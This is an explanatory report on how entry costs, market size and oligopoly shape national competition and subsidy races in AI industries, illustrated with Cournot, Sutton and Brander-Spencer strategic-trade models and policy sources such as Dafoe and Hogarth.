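# How industry structure shapes national competition in AI: capital costs, the number of viable firms and the incentive to race

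## The argument and the concepts it rests on

A robotaxi company and a translation service both sell the output of machine-learning systems, but the robotaxi company has to develop a driving system, fit it to a fleet of cars, test it on public roads and satisfy regulators before it can carry many paying passengers. A translation service can start with published methods and rented computers, so there could plausibly be three or four robotaxi companies and a hundred translation services. The two markets differ in what economists call industry structure, meaning how many firms supply a market, how large they are and how hard it is for another to join them.

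An argument with roots in trade economics holds that governments are more likely to race over an industry with room for only a few firms worldwide than over one with room for many. For example, they would be more likely to race over robotaxis than over translation. In the early years, though, nobody could be sure that the robotaxi industry would have room for only a few firms. In 2017, when several dozen companies were working on autonomous cars, the technology analyst Benedict Evans asked in *Winner-takes-all effects in autonomous cars* whether one or two of them would drive out the rest or whether five or ten could go on competing indefinitely.

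The argument is that high entry costs leave room for only a few firms, which earn unusually high profits and control who gets the product. A government therefore gains if one of those firms is its own. Rival governments reason the same way, so each backs a firm and they race.

High entry costs give a government a reason to act only if the surviving firms earn high profits or can withhold supply. High profits are a reason to act only if enough of the money stays in the country that paid to win it. A national gain leads to a race only if other governments can realistically develop a competing firm of their own and would rather do that than buy from abroad.

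### From entry costs to few firms

A fixed cost does not depend on how much a firm sells. Training a translation model, for example, costs the same whether the model translates one page or a billion. A fixed cost is also sunk if the firm cannot recover it on leaving the market. A failed robotaxi company can resell its cars, but it would recover far less than it spent on years of road testing, if anything. Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, such as the computing time to translate another page or the energy, cleaning and wear of another robotaxi ride.

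Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driving system costs $1 billion a year to develop and maintain and that each ride costs $5 to supply. At 100 million rides a year, the average cost is $15 a ride. At 1 billion rides it is $6, and at 2 billion it is $5.50, after which further growth saves very little. The minimum efficient scale is the smallest output at which average cost is about as low as it can get. In this example, it is between 1 and 2 billion rides a year. If the world bought 4 billion rides a year, two to four firms could reach that scale.

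Translation has the same pattern of costs as AI, with an up-front cost and then very little cost per page, so that pattern cannot explain why the two industries differ. The difference depends on the size of the up-front cost relative to the market and on how much of it a newcomer would lose by failing.

Data can also reduce the number of viable firms. *AI and International Trade* (Goldfarb and Trefler, 2018) starts from the statistical rule that predictions improve with the square root of the number of observations, so a firm needs four times the data to halve its error. On that rule alone, a late entrant with a modest share of the data could predict almost as well as the leader. But Microsoft, in its dispute with Google over search quality, pointed out that it had billions of searches to learn from but perhaps two or three examples of any unusual query. If people choose a search engine for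 how it handles unusual queries, the larger firm attracts more users, collects more data and pulls further ahead.

The venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee concluded in his book *AI Superpowers* that AI tends naturally towards monopoly. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding admired much of the book in their 2018 Foreign Affairs review, *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, but questioned how far an advantage in data carries over from one task to another. A data set mostly helps with questions about that same data. Chinese firms may be unbeatable at predicting which news stories Chinese readers will open, but that teaches them little about anything else. If so, it makes more sense to assess concentration in each AI industry separately than in AI as a whole.

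### From few firms to a national gain

An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each one's decisions affect the others' profits. Large passenger jets are the usual example, since a price cut by Airbus affects Boeing's orders. Firms in an oligopoly can earn rent, which is profit above what it takes to keep capital and labour in the industry. If investors would stay for an 8 percent return but get 20 percent, the extra 12 percentage points are rent. Many suppliers offer a commodity-like product in near-equivalent form, so buyers can switch easily and margins are thin. For example, someone who dislikes one translation website's output can paste the same text into another.

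Goldfarb and Trefler use a model of search engines to explain how rents can become a national gain. In the model, a better chief scientist makes a better engine, and a firm's share of users rises at an increasing rate with quality, so a few firms end up with most of the world market. If the Chinese government subsidises Baidu, the Chinese search company, or shuts Google out, Baidu's share and profits rise, and China is better off both absolutely and relative to the United States. This is strategic-trade theory, which economists have developed since the early 1980s to explain when a government can shift rents from foreign firms to domestic ones.

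They concede that the assumption about market share is ad hoc and that several things would undo the result. Under free entry, firms enter until one more would make a loss, which leaves no rents to capture. Scale in data helps preserve rents by keeping newcomers out. A foreign government can retaliate, starting a trade war that leaves both countries worse off. Firms also learn to lobby for subsidies. Finally, knowledge leaks abroad. If everything that Canadian scientists discovered moved freely to the United States and China, a Canadian subsidy would help the world without helping Canada in particular. In 2018 the evidence on leakage was mixed, since AI researchers published their methods openly but clustered in a few cities.

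Profits also flow abroad. A national champion is a firm that a government supports or protects so that it can compete abroad, as several European governments did with Airbus. In his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, the technology investor Ian Hogarth uses "domestic champion" to mean a global commercial leader in AI with its headquarters in a given country, such as Google, whether or not the government contributed to its success. By this definition, only the United States and China had any. But the location of a firm's headquarters is a poor guide to who collects its profits. Hogarth cites Jeffrey Ding's observation that the South African company Naspers held about a third of Tencent, the Chinese internet company, and Yahoo held 15 percent of Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. Tax is a better reason for a country to want the headquarters because, according to Hogarth, the big technology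 companies pay even less tax outside their home markets than inside them.

Governments can also change how many firms the world has room for, by splitting one world market into several national ones. Goldfarb and Trefler's figures for July 2017 gave Google 1.8 billion monthly visitors and Bing, Yahoo and Baidu about half a billion each. Baidu was on that list partly because China had kept Google out. So where a handful of national firms exist alongside a handful of anxious governments, we cannot assume that the small number of firms caused the anxiety.

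The same doubt applies to the data loop. *The U.S. Versus China . . . Versus the Rest?*, a post on the political-science blog Duck of Minerva, points out that the logic of natural monopoly could apply to firms or to countries, depending on whether data and algorithms cross corporate and national borders.

### From a national gain to a race

High entry costs limit both the number of firms and the number of governments that can afford to back one. In 2018 Hogarth thought many governments could still afford it. The leading companies' computing costs ran to hundreds of millions of dollars, which is small next to a national budget, so in principle Germany, Singapore, the UK or Canada could compete head to head with the United States and China. *The Great AI Game*, a paper from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), reaches nearly the opposite view. It argues that because there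 are near monopolies at each layer of AI, no state outside the United States and China can realistically secure independent access to all of them, whatever it spends. If that is right, the incentive to race does not change steadily as costs rise. An industry can be cheap enough that no government needs a national champion, or so expensive that most governments give up on having one and the racing comes from the few that can still pay.

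In this argument, a race is a contest in which the reward depends on being ahead of rivals, so each side's effort raises the pressure on the others. Writers on AI use the word "race" for three different contests.

Firms race each other for customers and staff. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford, objected in a podcast interview to calling this an arms race, since there is nothing military about Google and Facebook bidding for the same researchers (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*). Translation companies can compete as fiercely as any other firms without attracting government attention.

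States race economically when each spends money or bends its trade rules to have the leading firms at home. This is mainly what Hogarth means by an arms race. He uses the term figuratively, for a competition in which the value each side creates depends partly on its strength relative to the other. The chain from entry costs to government support explains only this economic race.

A military race between states is about weapons and relative power. Hogarth counts it as a smaller, literal component, made up of autonomous weapons and the means of cyberattack and defence. It can occur without an oligopoly, or even a market. In the interview, Dafoe worried that it hardly requires a real technology either, because one state's belief that another is racing can be enough. His example was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Newspapers treated it as doctrine, but Putin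 had said it off the cuff, on television, while congratulating Russian students on their science projects.

Politicians seldom distinguish between the three kinds of race. The Trump administration's action plan of July 2025 was titled "Winning the AI Race", and *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, describes the plan's premise as a single contest whose winner takes all the economic, military and geopolitical prizes. Babic and Wong (2026) find the same zero-sum framing in industry, for instance in the argument for export controls on chips made by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Such statements show that people believe in a race, but they are poor evidence of which kind.

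Announced budgets can also be a poor guide to actual spending. Hogarth lists China's semiconductor fund among the key events of the race and cites a bank's estimate of about $140 billion in total investment. Zwetsloot and colleagues found that the fund, which other analysts had put at $150 billion, had invested only $12 billion since 2014. By comparison, Samsung spent nearly $27 billion on its semiconductor plants and equipment in 2017.

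### How the argument entered AI policy

In *AI and Trade*, a conference draft dated September 2017, the economists Goldfarb and Trefler (2017) began to ask how trade theory applies to AI. Section 5 of *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda published in August 2018, takes up the subject for people who work on AI governance. Dafoe observes that success in AI seems to show large returns to scale, as with Google, and gains from clustering, as in Silicon Valley. He attributes the returns to scale partly to the loop between users and data and partly to the high fixed and low marginal costs of AI services. If these trends last, a few firms could capture most of the value from supplying AI to the world. Countries without an AI industry already worried about missing the most rewarding part of the production chain. Dafoe argues, drawing on strategic-trade theory, that these concerns could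 lead to "AI mercantilism" or "AI nationalism", in which countries devote substantial resources to keeping AI capabilities at home and supporting their champions.

The passage is tentative, and much of it consists of questions. One is whether a country such as Canada can keep the returns on its investment or will lose its talent to Silicon Valley regardless. Another is whether countries might support domestic or allied consortia of AI companies to compete in industries that look naturally oligopolistic. The second question is an early form of the comparative claim, because it makes state support depend on the structure of the particular industry. Dafoe adds that this kind of economic analysis is most relevant while AI does not yet offer a strategic military benefit, though he thinks many of its insights also apply to international security.

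In the earlier interview with Wiblin and Harris, he had been blunter, saying that AI might be a "natural global oligopoly" and that countries might each build up a champion, as they once did with oil companies, cars and commercial aircraft. Cars fit awkwardly on that list, because the world has long had room for many carmakers and governments cultivated their own anyway.

Dafoe cites Hogarth's June 2018 essay for the term "AI nationalism". Hogarth's central prediction was that progress in machine learning would push states to protect national champions, block foreign takeovers and compete for talent. He ranked nine things a government can do from the most to the least common, starting with research funding and ending with nationalisation. Direct investment in companies, buying their products and blocking acquisitions fell in between. He expected governments to make much more use of the rarer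 measures. There were already signs of this. Germany had failed to stop a Chinese firm from buying the robot maker Kuka in 2016, and by January 2018 France had announced that foreign takeovers of AI companies would require government approval. Hogarth cared most about the case of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for £400 million. He asked whether the UK should have blocked the sale, and even whether it should try to reverse it.

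Hogarth and Dafoe give different reasons for nationalism, so they should not be counted as two sources for the same theory. Dafoe traces it to returns to scale and the small number of firms they leave. Hogarth traces it mostly to the size of the stakes. He argues that machine learning will remake economies, armies and science, so governments cannot leave it alone. He does raise the possibility of a natural monopoly in road transport, and asks whether the state, a British company or a multinational such as Uber should run it. But he mentions machine translation and self-driving cars without suggesting that governments would treat them differently. The two are also not fully independent, because they moved in the same small circle. Hogarth thanks Ding, and Dafoe thanks Zwetsloot and Toner.

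He also offers a third reason, which is the industries a country already has. The car industry was over 10 percent of Germany's economy and 4 percent of Britain's, so self-driving cars would affect Germany more. A German government that heavily subsidized autonomous driving might be responding to the small number of leading positions in a new industry, to the importance of AI in general, or to its existing carmakers, and the subsidy would look much the same in each case. Translation helps separate these explanations because it is also AI, but entry is cheap and there is no large existing industry to defend.

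## How entry costs and market size limit the number of firms

Whether an industry is expensive to enter depends on the size of its market. If customers spend $2 billion a year on a product, a fixed cost of $1 billion a year per firm leaves room for little more than one firm. If they spend $1 trillion, the same cost leaves room for about thirty. These estimates of the number of firms come from a model of Cournot competition, in which rival firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on their total output.

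### The simplest case

Suppose customers spend a fixed total, S, on a product each year, whatever its price, and N firms make it at the same marginal cost, c. If the firms together produce Q units a year, each unit sells for S/Q. A firm that sells one more unit receives the price of that unit but slightly lowers the price of everything else it sells, so each firm expands only until the net gain in revenue equals c. The price then settles at c × N/(N − 1), which leaves 1/N of the price as margin over marginal cost. Each firm has 1/N of total sales, so it earns a margin of S/N² a year.

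The margin has to cover the firm's fixed cost, F. Firms keep entering as long as S/N² is at least F, so entry stops near N = √(S/F). With S at $100 billion a year, the results are:

| Fixed cost per firm | Number of firms | Sales per firm | Margin as share of price | Margin per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 | $10 billion | 10% | $1 billion |
| $4 billion | 5 | $20 billion | 20% | $4 billion |
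| $25 billion | 2 | $50 billion | 50% | $25 billion |

At a fixed cost of $1 billion, an eleventh firm would reduce everyone's margin to about $0.83 billion, and all eleven would lose money.

The number of firms, N, is squared because a new rival takes some of the existing firms' customers and also lowers the price every firm gets. As a result, the number of firms halves if the fixed cost quadruples and doubles if the market quadruples.

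The square root is specific to this model, but the general pattern also holds in others. Polo (2019), in *Entry games and free entry equilibria*, analyzes models in which firms choose quantities, set prices for differentiated products or form cartels. In all of them, profit per firm falls as the number of firms rises, so higher fixed costs reduce the number of firms and a larger market increases it.

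Tougher competition also means fewer firms. Suppose the firms in the example could hold their margin at 20 percent of the price no matter how many firms there were. They would share $20 billion a year, and a fixed cost of $1 billion would leave room for twenty firms instead of ten. Fine (1996) contrasts this with the textbook ideal of perfect competition, in which fierce competition and large numbers of firms go together. A small number of firms could therefore mean either weak or unusually harsh competition.

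### The assumptions behind the formula

S is an annual figure, so F must be one too. If a firm spends $10 billion on a design that will last ten years, F is more than $1 billion a year because investors also want a return, and a higher one if they might lose everything. Pindyck calculates in *Sunk Costs and Risk-Based Barriers to Entry* that, under reasonable assumptions, the risk-adjusted cost of entry is far larger than the amount a firm directly sinks. Using published development budgets for F would therefore tend to overstate the number of viable firms.

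The model assumes that all firms are identical and that all decide whether to enter before any of them starts to sell. Polo defends the first assumption as reasonable in the long run, since patents and private know-how tend to give less of an advantage over time. But in a young industry the leader may be years ahead, and it can also discourage others, for example by building more capacity than it needs. The assumption that total spending is fixed is also unrealistic. It fails completely when there is only one firm, which could then keep raising its price without losing revenue.

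The formula also treats the world as one market. Suppose two governments each shut out the other's firms, leaving two markets of $50 billion each. With a fixed cost of $4 billion, each market has room for three firms. The world then has six firms instead of five, but each customer can choose from only three.

Polo shows that when products are identical, free entry brings in more firms than is best for society, because a newcomer takes some sales that existing firms could have made. In the example with ten firms, the tenth lowers the price by a little over 1 percent, which saves customers about $1.2 billion a year. But the tenth firm costs another $1 billion to run and lowers the industry's total margin by $1.1 billion, so the world is worse off by about $0.9 billion. Governments that each want a firm of their own could add to this duplication.

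### Why a larger market may not have room for more firms

If the market in the example grew from $100 billion to $400 billion and the fixed cost stayed at $4 billion, the number of firms would double from five to ten. But the fixed cost might rise too, because a larger market makes having the best product more valuable, so firms may spend more on research or advertising. Economists call this spending an endogenous sunk cost because firms choose how much to spend when they compete. The cost of a minimum-sized factory or a licence is exogenous because it depends on technology or law.

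The economist John Sutton developed most of the theory. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (Sutton 2007, first published in 1991), he compared twenty food and drink markets in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the United States. For products that firms advertised little, such as salt and sugar, the minimum level of concentration fell as the market grew. For heavily advertised products, such as frozen food and breakfast cereals, the largest firms kept a substantial share even in the largest markets.

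Sutton's later book, *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), extends the theory to research. Whether an industry stays concentrated depends on how much a firm could gain by heavily outspending its rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm could earn a margin equal to 30 percent of the industry's sales if it spent three times as much on research as the largest existing firm. Suppose also that the industry has a thousand equal firms, each with 0.1 percent of sales. None of them can spend more than its revenue for long, so a newcomer could spend three times as much as any of them for at most 0.3 percent of industry sales and earn 30 percent.

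An industry this fragmented would not last. The newcomer's plan is profitable until the largest firm spends 10 percent of industry sales on research, and a firm needs at least 10 percent of those sales to afford that. Every figure in the calculation is a share of the market, so the result is the same whether the market is worth $1 billion or $1 trillion.

Sutton calls the measure of this effect alpha, and in the example it is 30 percent divided by three, or 0.1. Vahaly's review of the book describes alpha as a ratio of a new entrant's profitability to what existing firms spend on research. Another review, *Technological concentrations* in Times Higher Education, praises the book but raises some problems with its attempt to match neat theories with messy evidence. One difficulty is that alpha depends on what would happen if a firm tried to outspend the leaders, and in many industries nobody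 has tried.

Polo illustrates the same idea with a small model by the economist Richard Schmalensee, in which prices are fixed and firms compete only through advertising. If one firm spends twice as much as another, it gets 2^γ times as many customers, so γ (gamma) measures how strongly customers respond to advertising. When γ is 1 or less, the number of firms grows without limit as the market grows. When γ is between 1 and 2, the number rises toward a limit of γ/(γ − 1), which is three firms if γ is 1.5 and five if γ is 1.25.

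Suppose γ is 1.25 and each firm has a fixed cost of $1 billion on top of its advertising. If all the firms together earn $50 billion a year over marginal cost, the market has room for three, and each spends about $14 billion on advertising. If the market becomes ten times as large, it has room for only one more firm, and each of the four spends about $117 billion. If advertising had no effect on customers, the same growth would raise the number of firms from 50 to 500.

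Whether a larger market supports more firms depends on how firms pay for quality. A newspaper that hires another reporter pays the same salary whether it has ten thousand readers or a million, while a restaurant that buys better fish pays more for every plate. Berry and Waldfogel explain in *Product Quality and Market Size* that when quality comes from fixed costs, the firm with the better product can also undercut its rivals, so a large market can stay concentrated. When quality raises the cost of each unit, good and cheap versions sell at different prices, and a larger market has room for more firms. Software is more like the newspaper, because a better program often costs little more to supply to each user.

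In *Natural Oligopolies*, Shaked and Sutton (1983) showed that in a large class of cases price competition limits the number of firms that can survive, however low their fixed costs are. If the best product costs only slightly more to supply than the others, its maker can price it so low that nobody will buy the others at prices that cover their costs. Their *Product Differentiation and Industrial Structure* (1987) developed the idea that some combinations of technology and taste keep an industry concentrated no matter how large the economy becomes.

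*Where Are We in the Competition-Innovation Debate?* points out that market structure and innovation are determined together. In Sutton's theory, both result from how much firms can gain by improving the product. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that concentration causes heavy research spending, or the reverse.

### Learning, data and networks

A newcomer may face higher entry costs than the pioneers did. One reason is learning by doing: firms get better at making a product as they make more of it. If each doubling of a firm's total output cuts its unit cost by 20 percent, a firm that has made eight times as much as a newcomer is three doublings ahead and has about half the newcomer's unit cost. The newcomer would have to sell at a loss until it caught up, and those losses are in effect part of its cost of entry.

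Learning keeps rivals out only if it stays inside the firm. Engineers take much of what they know to their next employer, and competitors can buy a product and take it apart. If the lessons appear in published research, a newcomer can start with them. The advantage also shrinks with time, since a firm that has made a million units has to make another million to cut its unit cost by the next 20 percent.

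The loop between users and data can have a similar effect, especially for rare cases such as unusual search queries. The effect is weaker where customers do not notice small differences in error rates. Firms can also use better methods to get more from the same data, so published research helps smaller firms.

Network effects can make a product more valuable to customers even if the product itself does not improve. Oxera's *Death of an old star…evolution of a new one?* defines them as a benefit to each customer that grows with the number of other customers, and it groups their sources into trust and reputation, bandwagons and personal connections. Someone choosing a messaging service wants the one that friends already use, so firms compete for the whole market rather than for a share of it. Common standards weaken this effect. A customer of a small telephone company can call customers of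 every other company, so it matters much less which company is largest. Newcomers also benefit if people can easily use two services at once. Someone who needs a letter translated has little reason to care how many others use the same translation tool, except that their use may have provided data to improve it.

Imitation, staff mobility and publication all spread knowledge, but a newcomer that understands the technology may still find it very difficult to enter the market because it lacks other assets. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj distinguish between knowledge that a firm can keep to itself and the complementary assets needed to use it, such as computing facilities, private training data and feedback from users. They note that Google and Amazon came to dominate search and online retail even though competitors understood their technology well. In generative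 AI, they expected patents and secrecy to eventually stop protecting firms' knowledge, but control over complementary assets to keep the market concentrated.

### Why few firms may not mean high profits

The trade policies that the argument relies on require a market with few sellers. *Strategic Trade Policy* (Brander, 1995) excludes perfect competition from the subject by definition, because under perfect competition no firm's choices affect another firm's profits. But high entry costs alone do not produce profits worth competing for.

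In the earlier table, each firm's margin exactly covers its fixed cost, so no firm earns rent. The two firms at the bottom, for example, each earn $25 billion a year over marginal cost and have a fixed cost of $25 billion. Firms earn rent in this model when the market is a little too small for another firm. If the fixed cost were $12 billion, a third firm would earn about $11 billion over marginal cost and would stay out. The two existing firms would each keep $13 billion a year above their fixed cost.

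Such gaps can be much larger when there are few firms. The textbook chapter *Cournot Industry Performance* uses a different demand curve, and its formula implies that two firms together can keep at most about 39 percent of what a monopolist would earn. The limit is about 15 percent for five firms and about 5 percent for ten. Rents can therefore be large when there are few firms, but they can also be zero.

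Profits can also be negative. In Bertrand competition, rival firms choose prices instead of quantities. If two firms sell identical products at a marginal cost of $5 and one charges $8, the other can charge $7.99 and take every customer. The first firm then has a reason to charge $7.98, and the undercutting continues until the price is $5. At that price, neither firm earns anything towards its fixed cost. With a fixed cost of $4 billion, two Bertrand competitors would each lose $4 billion in the market that had room for five Cournot competitors. As *Oligopoly made simple* (2007) emphasises, the two models imply very different relationships between concentration and the margin over marginal cost.

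Which model fits better depends partly on how quickly firms can add capacity. An aircraft maker that cuts its price cannot quickly build planes for all its rival's customers, so it has less reason to start a price war. A software firm can often serve a rival's customers within days by renting more computers. Differences between products also reduce price competition, because some customers will pay extra for the version they prefer. Profits are most at risk when firms have large sunk costs, spare capacity and products that customers cannot tell apart.

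A second firm would not enter a market if it foresaw a price war. But firms may misjudge the market, and once they have sunk their money, they have little reason to leave as long as the price covers marginal cost. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* tests for this effect in 31 chemical products. For a given market size and cost of entry, products with higher sunk costs relative to variable costs had more producers. This is more consistent with sunk costs discouraging exit than with sunk costs deterring entry. An industry that is expensive to enter can therefore have more firms than it can support, perhaps for years.

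Firms can also spend their margins trying to outdo each other. In the advertising example, each of the three firms earns almost $17 billion over marginal cost but keeps less than $2 billion after paying for advertising and the other fixed cost. A government that looked only at the firms' sales or margins would greatly overestimate the profit available.

Firms can avoid a price war more easily when there are few of them. In one of Polo's models, firms charge the monopoly price as long as everyone else does. If any firm undercuts, they switch permanently to Bertrand competition, which eliminates their profits. The firm that undercuts therefore takes the whole industry's profit once and nothing afterward, while a firm that cooperates gets its share every year. If firms value next year's profit at 80 percent of this year's, up to five of them can sustain the monopoly price. With six, each firm's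 share is so small that undercutting is more profitable.

At the other extreme, even a monopolist may earn no rent. Suppose another firm could enter overnight, undercut the monopolist, and resell all its equipment at full value when the monopolist responded. The monopolist would have to keep its price down to average cost to prevent this. Economists call such a market contestable. The idea helped to inspire the deregulation of American airlines in the late 1970s, since an airline can move its planes to another route if one fails. But according to Polo, the established airlines kept the most profitable airport slots, reorganised their routes around large hubs and, after an unsettled early period, kept newcomers out. Contestability is even less likely where most of the cost is research or testing, because a firm cannot resell that work if it fails.

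Quick imitation can take profits away from the firm that paid for the research. Rasmusen's *Entry* gives an example with two hypothetical firms, each of which can innovate or wait to imitate the other. If imitation leads to Bertrand pricing, an innovator loses 1 whatever its rival does, while a firm that imitates gets 0, so neither innovates. If the product market stays profitable, a lone innovator earns 1 and its imitator earns 2. Each firm would then rather innovate than have neither do so, but would most like to imitate the other.

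## How few sellers give a government a reason to subsidise

A government that pays its firms to export usually makes its country poorer. In a competitive market, the subsidy lowers the price foreigners pay, and the country's taxpayers cover the difference. Brander and Spencer (1984), in *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry*, showed that an export subsidy can instead benefit the country when only a few firms share the market, because each unit then sells for more than it costs to make. Their model, published in a journal in 1985, became the standard account of how a subsidy can shift profit from one country to another.

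### One firm in each country

In the model, a home firm and a foreign firm make identical products and sell them only in a third country. They are Cournot competitors, meaning each chooses its output taking the other's as given. Before they choose, the home government announces a subsidy for each unit its firm exports. Brander and Spencer work in algebra, so the figures below are this report's own calculations, which apply their equations to an invented market.

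Suppose the price minus the unit cost equals 120 − Q, where Q is the two firms' total output. If the foreign firm makes y units, the home firm earns the most by making (120 − y)/2, and the foreign firm follows the same rule. Both firms follow this rule when each makes 40 units. Each unit then earns a profit of 40, so each country earns 1,600.

The home firm would earn more if the foreign firm believed it was going to make 60 units. The foreign firm would then make only 30, and the home firm would earn 30 on each of its units, or 1,800. But the foreign firm has no reason to believe this, because if it did cut back to 30, the home firm's most profitable output would be 45. A subsidy of 30 a unit makes an output of 60 credible, because it raises the home firm's most profitable output to that level.

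The home firm's profit rises from 1,600 to 3,600. The subsidy costs the government 1,800, leaving the country with 1,800, or 200 more than before. With a subsidy of s per unit, the home country's income is (40 + 2s/3) × (40 − s/3), which is highest when s is 30. The foreign country's income falls to 900. The price falls by 10, so buyers in the third country gain 850, over four times the gain of the country that pays for the subsidy.

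The gain from a subsidy depends on a foreign rival that will back down. Brander and Spencer show that if the home firm had the world market to itself, any subsidy would reduce the country's income.

The case for a subsidy also depends on the government committing to it before firms make their decisions. Brander describes congressional testimony that Boeing and other exporters set their prices before the US Export-Import Bank decided how much to subsidise foreign buyers. A firm that expects a subsidy can raise its price and let the subsidy offset the increase for the buyer. In the simplest model, each extra dollar on the price brings an extra dollar of subsidy, and the government would lose nothing by abolishing the programme.

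### When both governments subsidise

The foreign government can do the same calculation. If it pays a subsidy of s* a unit, the home government's best subsidy is 30 − s*/4, so both governments settle on 24 a unit. Each firm then makes 48 units and earns 24 on each before the subsidy, so each country earns 1,152. The table lists the home country's income first and the foreign country's second.

| | Foreign government pays nothing | Foreign government pays 24 |
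|---|---|---|
| **Home government pays nothing** | 1,600 and 1,600 | 1,024 and 1,792 |
| **Home government pays 24** | 1,792 and 1,024 | 1,152 and 1,152 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each government does better by paying the subsidy, whatever the other does, so both pay and each country ends up with 448 less than if neither had.

The two countries would earn the most together if both taxed exports. With a tax of 30 a unit, each firm would make 30 units and each country would earn 1,800, because the firms would together charge the monopoly price. But if one government kept its tax, the other country could earn about 2,800 by switching to a subsidy. Brander and Spencer therefore expected international rules against subsidies to need regular reinforcement.

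Buyers benefit from the rivalry. When both governments pay 24, the price falls by 16 and the third country gains 1,408, more than the two producing countries lose together. A country with no firm in the industry should therefore welcome a subsidy war between those that have one. It can also use a tariff to collect some of the subsidies. Brander and Spencer find that with straight-line demand its best tariff equals the sum of the two subsidies. With that tariff, each producing country in the example would earn about 588, compared with 900 if neither paid subsidies and the buyer still set its best tariff.

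The model explains why two governments might both subsidise, but not why they would escalate as in a race. The foreign subsidy makes the market less profitable, so the home government's best subsidy falls from 30 to 24.

### More firms on each side

Now suppose the home country has n firms and the foreign country has m, and only the home government pays a subsidy. The same equations give the home country an income of

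n × (120 − ns) × (120 + (m + 1)s) / (n + m + 1)².

A small subsidy raises this only if n is less than m + 1. At the best subsidy, the gain is

3,600 × (m + 1 − n)² / [(m + 1) × (n + m + 1)²].

| Home firms | Foreign firms | Best subsidy per unit | Home income without it | Home income with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 1,600 | 1,800 | 200 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 1,152 | 1,200 | 48 |
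| 5 | 5 | 2 | 595 | 600 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 40 | 900 | 1,200 | 300 |
| 1 | 3 | 45 | 576 | 900 | 324 |
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 294 | 600 | 306 |
| 1 | 10 | 55 | 100 | 327 | 227 |

The gain from a subsidy almost disappears once each country has five firms. The home firms take sales from each other as well as from foreigners, and a subsidy encourages them to do more of both. Brander credits the economist Avinash Dixit with the general point that a country with many firms and few foreign rivals should tax exports instead. With three home firms and one foreign firm, for example, a tax of 10 a unit raises the home country's income from 1,728 to 1,800.

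If a country has only one firm, its gain from a subsidy rises until there are about three foreign firms and then declines slowly, because there are more rivals to take sales from but less profit on each sale. In an industry of ten firms, the gain is about 5 if each country has five of them and about 241 if the home country has only one. The case for a subsidy therefore depends on how the firms are divided between countries as well as on how many there are. A government with one national champion could have a good reason to subsidise it even in an industry that looks fairly crowded.

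But the dilemma also gets worse as more governments subsidise. If four countries had one firm each and all four governments subsidised, each country would earn about 199, compared with 576 without subsidies.

### What the money costs

So far, a dollar of public money has counted the same as a dollar of profit. But taxes discourage work and investment, and Brander cites estimates that raising a dollar of revenue costs the economy between $1.17 and $1.56. At $1.17, the best subsidy in the two-firm example drops from 30 to about 10, and the gain drops from 200 to about 32. If raising a dollar costs more than $1.33, no subsidy is worth paying.

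Foreign shareholders similarly weaken the case for a subsidy, because their share of the profit leaves the country while domestic taxpayers fund the whole subsidy. In the example, a government that ignores foreigners' profits gains from a subsidy only if foreigners own less than a quarter of the firm. Naspers owned about a third of Tencent in 2018, which would have been too much.

Brander and Spencer find that the best subsidy is usually higher when people at home also buy the product and the subsidy applies to everything the firm makes. This is because firms with market power sell too little at home as well as abroad, and the subsidy lowers the price in both markets.

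### If firms compete on price

*Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly* (Eaton and Grossman, 1986) made the best-known objection to the model, which is that the government should generally tax exports if the firms choose prices instead of quantities.

Suppose the two products differ a little and each firm sells 60 units, minus its own markup over unit cost, plus half its rival's markup. Each firm charges a markup of 40, sells 40 units and earns 1,600, as before. If the home government taxes exports at about 5 a unit, the home firm raises its markup to about 43 and the foreign firm raises its own to about 41. The home country then earns 1,607, including the tax revenue, and the foreign country earns 1,658 although its government does nothing. If the home government instead paid the subsidy of 30 a unit that was best under quantity competition, its country's income would fall to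 1,296.

The difference comes from how the rival reacts. A Cournot rival produces less when it expects the home firm to produce more, so the home firm gains by looking aggressive. Under Bertrand competition, the home firm does better by looking restrained, because the rival cuts its price when it expects the home firm to do so. In Eaton and Grossman's analysis, the best policy depends on the gap between how foreign firms respond and how the home firm expects them to. A Cournot firm wrongly assumes that its rival's output is fixed, and the government gains by correcting for this. Free trade is best if the firm's expectations are accurate.

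I think this weakens the argument about racing more than the argument about subsidies. Under price competition, one government's best policy also helps the other, which gains eight times as much in the example. A market with few sellers would then give governments a reason to act, but not a reason to race.

### If new firms can enter

These calculations hold the number of firms fixed. With one home firm and nine foreign ones, the best subsidy would cut each foreign firm's earnings from about 119 to 36, and any firm that needed more than 36 a year to cover its fixed costs would eventually leave. High profits would also attract new firms, and free entry could leave no rent for a subsidy to shift. Brander points out that the original argument can still work where the market has no room for another profitable firm, or where some firms have lower costs than the rest.

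Etro (2011), in *Endogenous Market Structures and Strategic Trade Policy*, argues that free entry strengthens the case for subsidies. In his model, governments announce their subsidies before firms decide whether to enter, and a subsidy is the best policy under both quantity and price competition.

In one of his examples, variable cost per unit rises with output. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each firm has a fixed cost of 600 and the market has room for nine firms. Each makes 20 units at an average cost of 40, which is also the price, so none earns a profit. If the home government pays its firm a subsidy of 40 a unit, the firm makes 40 units. One foreign firm stays out, the others still make 20 each, and the price doesn't change. The home firm's average cost falls to 35 because it spreads its fixed cost over twice as many units. Its profit, including the subsidy, is 1,800. The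 subsidy costs the government 1,600, so the country gains 200.

Without the subsidy, the home firm would hold back its output to keep the price up. With free entry it does not need to, because when it produces more, fewer foreign firms enter and the price stays the same. An export tax would fail even under price competition, because the higher prices would attract more firms.

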